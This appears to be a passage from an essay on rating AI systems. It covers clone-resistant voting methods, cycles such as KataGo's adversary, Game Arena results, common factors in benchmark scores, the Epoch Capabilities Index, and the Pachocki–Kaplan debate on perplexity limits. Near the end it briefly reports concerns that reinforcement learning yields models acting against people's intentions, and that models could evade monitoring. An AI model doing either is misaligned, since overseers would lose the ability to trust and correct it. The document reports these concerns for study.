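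The held-back votes are good evidence that spreading the choice protects minorities, but the evidence for these four models is weaker. Only 2,565 of the votes came from Chinese prompts, an average of about ten for each of the 253 pairs of models. One of the sharpest disagreements between languages that Khalaf and colleagues report is over Gemini 2.0 Flash and Opus 4. Voters preferred Opus 4 on English prompts and Gemini on prompts in the other three languages, but the Chinese preference was based on five comparisons and the Russian on ten, so chance could easily have reversed either.

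Clones still don't affect robust lotteries, even when the copies are worse than the original. But robust lotteries lose the guarantee about combining groups, and their results depend on which groups the analyst chooses. LMArena's public data identify users only by the language of their prompts. Dividing the same votes by profession or type of task might give different winners.

### Prompts as a third player

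Anyone can submit a prompt to an open leaderboard any number of times, so prompts can have clones too. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) simulated developers aiming for the highest Elo rating. Each new model improved mainly at the skill the prompts tested most often. Adding prompts that best separated the existing models, as some test designers do, made this specialisation worse.

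Their remedy is a game with three players. One player chooses a prompt, and two others, the king and the rebel, each choose a model to answer it. A judge compares the two answers, and the player whose answer it prefers scores. The rebel gets the worst possible score for choosing the same model as the king. The prompt player scores when the two answers differ clearly in quality, so it looks for prompts that separate good models. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose on average by switching to it from the equilibrium.

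Such a game can have many equilibria, just as driving on the left and driving on the right are both stable conventions. Choosing the most evenly spread one would still give a model or prompt with many clones a larger share of the starting mixture. Liu and colleagues therefore measure evenness in a way that counts a group of clones as one choice.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 17 models and 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. They then added copies of prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even after 500. Without the copies, only a few models' places differed between the two rankings, by one or two. The test shows that the method resists repeated prompts. Liu and colleagues warn that judges may favour their own answers, so the test isn't good evidence that Gemini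 1.5 Pro was the best model.

The method also needs a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt. Liu and colleagues collected eight for each, more than half a million in total. Leaderboard visitors could not supply these, because most prompts get a single vote on a single pair. Ordinary computers can handle the calculation for tens of thousands of prompts and tens of models, but larger sets would be difficult. The guarantee no longer holds exactly for prompts that are merely similar, although the rankings changed only gradually in Liu and colleagues' tests.

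Marris and colleagues avoid choosing among equilibria. Their deviation ratings allow the players to coordinate, as drivers do when they follow the same traffic light. The method looks for a coordinated plan that minimises the largest gain any player could make by switching to a fixed choice. It then holds that value constant and minimises the next largest gain, and so on. These values are the ratings. Several plans may achieve them, but the ratings are always unique, and clones do not change them. Each step is a linear program, a type of problem that computers solve efficiently, but the table still needs an entry for every combination of two models and a prompt.

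### When repetition carries information

In the pentathlon, swimming and tennis produced the same order, so a method that ignores clones of tasks treats them as one event. If we delete tennis, Farah and Dana are level at two events each, and the Borda count gives Dana 5 points to Farah's 4. Farah therefore wins only if both events count. Counting them once would be reasonable if they were the same race held twice, but they are different sports that happened to rank three people alike, and a good all-round athlete deserves credit for both. The results table is the same in either case, so we can't use it to tell which case applies.

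*Evaluating Agents* objects that Nash averaging leaves no way to give some tasks more weight than others. On a leaderboard, half the prompts may be about programming because half the users are programmers, and someone choosing a model for those users wants that proportion to count. Liu and colleagues agree that ignoring repeated votes goes against the spirit of voting theory, but they think protecting only against cloned models is not enough when one person can submit the same prompt hundreds of times.

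The case for ignoring cloned models is stronger, because a user can't learn whether A is better than B by counting the companies that offer something like model C. A developer can, however, learn something about demand from how many people ask a certain kind of question. Voting rules such as maximal lotteries fit this distinction because they ignore copies of competitors but count every voter. An organiser can also give tasks explicit weights. Someone could still manipulate these voting rules by flooding the leaderboard with prompts, so the organiser has to find and remove those votes.

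Nash averaging ignored 50 of the 54 Atari games. Duplication explains little of this, because *Evaluating Agents* found that no two games ranked the eight programs in the same order. The method dropped those games because they did not help the side choosing the games to hold down the best programs' scores. Ignoring them makes sense for a developer who expects an opponent to seek out a program's weaknesses, as KataGo's adversary did. But people who play Atari games or ask a chatbot for help do not usually choose tasks to expose a program's weaknesses.

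## Whether the capability of AI systems fits on one scale

KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat its adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Triangles like this one support an argument that capability is not a single quantity:

1. If a capability scale exists for a group of players, anyone higher on it usually beats anyone lower down.
2. Some groups of players contain a cycle.
3. Therefore, no capability scale exists for those groups.

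The logic is sound, and KataGo's triangle is a real example, but the conclusion applies only to the players in the cycle and the game they played. Showing that AI capability in general has many dimensions would also require evidence that cycles are common among the systems in question, and the votes on language models gave no sign of large or frequent ones.

The first step also sets a strict requirement for a scale. A scale could instead report each player's average score against a fixed set of opponents. That average always exists, but the choice of opponents can determine how the players rank. For example, among the invented players in the earlier table, Strong averages 94% and Exploiter 14% against nine copies of Middling and one of Strong. Against nine copies of Strong and one of Middling, Strong averages 55% and Exploiter 88%.

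Changing the mix of opponents can reverse the ranking of two players unless the higher-ranked one does at least as well as the other against every opponent. A table of results where this holds for every pair is called strongly transitive. An AI system's average score likewise depends on which tasks are included. Nash averaging calculates the task weights from the results instead of leaving them to the analyst, but it can put all the weight on four Atari games out of 54.

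A single scale can also predict well even if it ranks some pairs wrongly. A pool of 100 players has 4,950 pairs. If the pool contains one cycle of three and is otherwise transitive, the best ranking has the wrong favourite in only one of them. In rock-paper-scissors, the best ranking is wrong about one of the three pairs. Whether one scale is good enough therefore depends on how many cycles there are and how lopsided their results are.

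### Whether some moves are simply better

Skill at chess might seem to be more than a summary of results, because some moves are better than others whoever the opponent is. Chess is finite and both players see the whole board, so every position is a win, a draw or a loss for the side to move if both play perfectly. Each move either preserves that result or worsens it. If a knight move works against attacking players but fails against patient ones who know how to refute it, the move was a mistake, and the attackers made another by missing the refutation. On this view, stronger players make fewer mistakes, and cycles arise because different opponents punish different mistakes.

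This argument ranks moves, but not players. Two chess programs that never make a mistake could still have very different Elo ratings. When several moves are equally sound, the first program might pick the one that people most often answer badly, while the second picks the one that is easiest to answer and offers a draw at every opportunity. If chess is a draw with perfect play, the first program would beat nearly everyone, and the second would draw with anyone who accepted its offers, including beginners.

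For imperfect players, the number of mistakes also depends on the opponent. KataGo makes few serious errors in ordinary games but makes a fatal one when the adversary steers it into forming a ring of stones. So counting its mistakes requires choosing a set of opponents, just as averaging its results does.

A better defence of a single scale is that differences in skill usually outweigh differences in style. Of two chess players picked at random, one is probably much stronger, and style will seldom change the result. Style matters more when players are close in strength, as the leading language models are, so a single scale may be least reliable for the comparisons that interest people most.

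### Cycles and uneven skill

A system can also be good at one task and bad at another, which is a separate reason to doubt a single scale. Neither uneven skill nor cycles implies the other. Suppose Anna usually beats Ben at chess and Ben usually beats Anna at poker. If both games have additive win tables, neither game contains a cycle. Conversely, three Go programs could solve exactly the same Go problems, do equally well at every other task, and still beat one another in a circle.

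Separate ratings for each task deal with uneven skill across tasks, but a cycle within one task requires a model such as mElo.

### Three games on Kaggle Game Arena

Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, has tested language models at three games: chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, published the results in September 2026, using models that were current in February. Eight models played all three games:

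| Model | Chess (Elo) | Poker (winnings) | Werewolf (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15 | 151 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | +5 | 124 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | +47 | 122 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | +27 | 39 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −95 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | +18 | 110 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | +13 | 96 |

Poker winnings are in big blinds per 100 hands, where the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets. In each of the other games, the lowest-rated model has a rating of zero. In chess, that model was DeepSeek V3.2.

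In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves. The other six try to identify them through discussion and vote them out, while the werewolves eliminate a player each night. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted one model as beating another when it was on the winning team and the other was on the losing team. Over 31,472 games, the winning margins put the eight models in a strict order, with no cycles. If coin tosses had decided the 28 pairings, the chance of no cycles would have been about 1 in 6,700.

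Random samples of 1,000 games from the data contained an average of two cycles each, but samples as large as the full data averaged only 0.05. The cycles in the smaller samples came from luck, like many of the cycles in records of human play. However, a Werewolf result also depends on six other players, and averaging over so many different teams could hide a real cycle between individual models.

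The poker results are harder to interpret. Each pair of models played 20,000 hands, in sessions of 100. To reduce the effect of luck, they played every series of deals twice, swapping cards and seats the second time. GPT-5.2 won the most chips and had a winning record against every opponent. GPT-5 mini lost by far the most chips, but it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. If a match was one session, each pair played 200 matches. If two players were equally good, a given one would win at least 55% of those matches about one time in eleven, but would almost never win 65%.

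Differences in playing style may explain the 65%. GPT-5 mini raised with 98% of its hands when it acted first. Gemini 3 Pro was the most cautious model in the tournament and folded 44% of the time when an opponent opened with a raise, so GPT-5 mini could win many small pots without a good hand. Other opponents folded less often and won chips from GPT-5 mini.

That result is part of a cycle if either Gemini model had a winning record against any of the other seven models, because GPT-5 mini had a losing record against all seven. Gemini 3 Flash's small overall profit makes this plausible but doesn't prove it, because a model can make a profit without winning most of its matches. Grok 4 finished third in chips with a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, partly because it won 90% of its matches against GPT-5 mini.

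The evidence for uneven skill is much clearer. Gemini 3 Pro came first at chess and Werewolf but lost money at poker. The two Claude models were well behind at chess but made money at poker. Among the eight models, the rank correlation is 0.62 between chess and Werewolf, 0.21 between poker and Werewolf, and 0.02 between chess and poker. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 would mean no relation. Eight models are too few to measure these correlations precisely, and the true correlation between chess and poker could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.7.

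The models' order in chess is unlikely to be due to the opening. Nearly all of them chose the same defence as Black, so Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran a second tournament from 20 common openings. The order stayed the same, except that the two Gemini models at the top swapped places.

In 12 of the 28 possible pairs of the eight models, the same model did better at all three games, compared with an expected seven if the three rankings were unrelated. For the other 16 pairs, the order depends on how much weight each game gets. The top model also depends on the method. GPT-5.2 has the best average rank, but Gemini 3 Pro ranks above each of the other models in at least two of the three games. Comparing every pair by which model ranks higher in most of the games produces no cycle.

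### A common factor in benchmark scores

Most tests of language models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks. Scores on different benchmarks agree far more than the rankings in chess and poker do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects these scores, finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.68 means that two benchmarks put about three quarters of all pairs of models in the same order.

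Factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study intelligence tests, looks for a few hidden quantities that could account for such correlations. A related method, principal component analysis, finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) applied both to a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. The main sample contained the 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, counting the same model at two effort settings as two configurations. When scores are rescaled so that every benchmark has the same spread, one weighted sum captures 79.4% of the total variation. A standard test that compares the data with random numbers found no evidence of a second factor.

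Other studies have found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. Its scores also came from Artificial Analysis, so this evidence is not fully independent. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found strong positive correlations among 14 benchmarks across 39 models released between 2019 and 2025.

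These high shares partly reflect the range of models. With n benchmarks that all have the same correlation r with one another, the first component's share is

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n.

Suppose each score is the sum of general progress and a skill specific to that benchmark. If general progress has three times the spread of each specific skill across models, the correlation r between any two benchmarks is 0.9, and the first principal component of twelve benchmarks explains 91% of the variance. Among models released at about the same time, general progress might vary only as much as each specific skill. The correlation would then be 0.5, and the first component's share would fall to 54%, even though the tasks and how they draw on skills are the same.

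Zhu tested this by removing the part of each score that release date predicts. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor's share of the variation shared across benchmarks fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. The sample is too small to measure the drop precisely, and the margin of error includes no drop at all. With only one configuration per model, the drop was larger, at 24 percentage points. A buyer choosing between this month's models can therefore expect less agreement between benchmarks than the headline figures suggest.

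The range of models may also explain part of the contrast with Game Arena, whose eight models all came out within about six months. Another possible reason is that chess and poker are less alike than typical benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* warns that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing. If so, their agreement reflects the choice of tests as well as the models.

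A large common factor in benchmark scores is evidence about how uneven models' skills are, but not about whether models can beat each other in a cycle, because every model gets the same tasks and the tasks don't adapt to its weaknesses.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index turns this common factor into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method, which puts models and benchmarks on the same scale:

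predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The formula is close to Elo's, with the benchmark as the opponent. The slope works much like Bertrand and colleagues' "consistency". On a benchmark with a steep slope, a small difference in capability makes a large difference to the score. Two models can be compared even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' results link those tests together. An old model can therefore be compared with a new one that is too capable for the old one's benchmarks.

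Epoch AI's index combines 41 benchmarks and gives higher scores to models that do well on harder ones. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. As with chess ratings, only the differences between scores have meaning. When the index was launched, a model that scored five points higher could complete software tasks roughly twice as long. Epoch AI leaves out leaderboards with Elo-style scores because the method requires scores between 0 and 1, so the index contains no ratings from head-to-head contests, where a cycle would arise.

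The formula predicts that a model with higher capability will do better than a model with lower capability on every benchmark. That prediction fails for specialised models, and Epoch AI notes that they may get a low index despite being very capable in their own field. Developers can also train for particular benchmarks, which would make the index too high.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks at what the single number leaves out. In the data behind the index, the first component captures about half the variance, less than in Zhu's analysis. The difference could be due to Epoch AI's more varied benchmarks or to the many missing scores it had to estimate. The second component separates models good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, from models good at vision and advanced mathematics. All five models at the agentic end were versions of Claude, and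 all five at the other end came from OpenAI.

This second component is only borderline significant, but Epoch AI treats it as a clue to why benchmarks agree so well. A single underlying ability may drive performance on all of them, so that improving it improves everything. Or the abilities may be separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. Either explanation would produce a large first component. The pattern for Claude slightly favours separate abilities, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

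If there is one underlying ability, a model with a high index should also do well on an entirely new kind of task. But if developers have improved many separate abilities, the index describes only the tasks they have worked on. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual, but nobody outside the developers knows what is unusual for a model, because its training data are secret.

### Profiles of several abilities

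The alternative to a single index is a profile, which scores each model on several abilities and gives each benchmark its own weights for them. Suppose model A scores 3 on visual puzzles and 1 on scientific knowledge, while model B scores 1 and 3. A benchmark that weights the two abilities 90% and 10% gives A 2.8 and B 1.2. A benchmark that weights them 10% and 90% reverses those results, and no single index can produce both rankings.

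Comparing AI systems with people requires more than one scale. Most adults can solve abstract visual puzzles that many language models can't, but they do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions that the same models answer well. Whether a single index ranks people above or below those models, it will be wrong about one of the two tasks.

A profile still can't represent a cycle within one task, because each benchmark weights the abilities in the same way for every model.

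It is also unclear how many abilities a profile should have. Zhu cites Burnell and colleagues, who found three factors among 29 models and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues, who found eight among 60 models and 44 benchmarks. The number depends partly on the statistical rule for deciding when to stop adding factors. Even with the number fixed, different sets of abilities and weights can fit the same scores equally well, much as different values of u and v can in mElo.

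Zhu's second test shows how much a profile can gain. Four of the twelve benchmarks are "economic", meaning that they imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. Zhu hid each of these in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven. These are the shares of the variation that each method explained:

| Information used for the prediction | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and model size | 46% |
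| One average score | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

The improvement from 77% to 81% is small but probably real. It also depends on the prediction method. With tree-based methods, which fitted these scores less well, the single average did better than the three factors. For most purposes, one average is nearly as good if the new task resembles the old ones. When Zhu hid one economic benchmark, the other three economic benchmarks were still among the eleven, so the test didn't measure how well an average predicts an unfamiliar kind of work.

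### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

A single scale would also be useful for limiting AI development, because developers could agree not to pass a set point on it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed such a scale in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), arguing that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the actual next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so the two measures always rank models in the same order.

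Pachocki prefers this measure because he thinks most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, in which it learns to predict a very large amount of text, and that later training mostly harnesses it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) summarises the proposal as one in which each developer would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would cross a limit only when its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a certain milestone.

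Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, report figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
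|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | about the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | about the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Similarly, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Loss has fallen quickly since then, so it reflects recent progress better than it reflected progress in those three years.

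The second drawback Kaplan names is that loss is easy to game. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan argues that a developer could, with very little effort, change its training so that the measured loss gets worse while the model stays just as capable. The developer could therefore hide the model's strength on this measure, whereas a chess player has to lose games to lower their rating.

The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this stage carries a greater risk of producing models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

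Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. Among reasoning models with public weights, the Epoch Capabilities Index at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as it did for the best such models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. Ivanov is unsure whether this result applies to private models, but if it holds for the leading ones, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, because developers under a cap would have more reason to improve everything else.

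Perplexity scores also use different units, because language models read text in pieces called tokens and developers divide text differently. Suppose two models compress the same passage equally well, to 3,000 bits. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800, they need 3 and 3.75 bits per token, which correspond to perplexities of 8 and 13.5. Measuring bits per character would solve this, but developers also test on different private texts. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' loss curves are comparable, not their heights. A common limit would require a common text, which developers would have to keep out of their training data.

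None of these objections involves cycles. Loss and the capability score each rank the models clearly, but they rank GPT-4.5 and o3 differently. Kaplan uses one single number as evidence against another, so the dispute is partly about which scale to use.

Errors in a scale also matter more when it is used to set a limit than when it is used to rank models. If an index puts a few models in the wrong order, a buyer may pay too much for the second-best one. If a specialised model has a low index but a dangerous skill, a limit based on that index would allow it. Kaplan proposes tracking three things besides loss: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much a model speeds up AI research. Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements, so both agree that loss should not be the only one.
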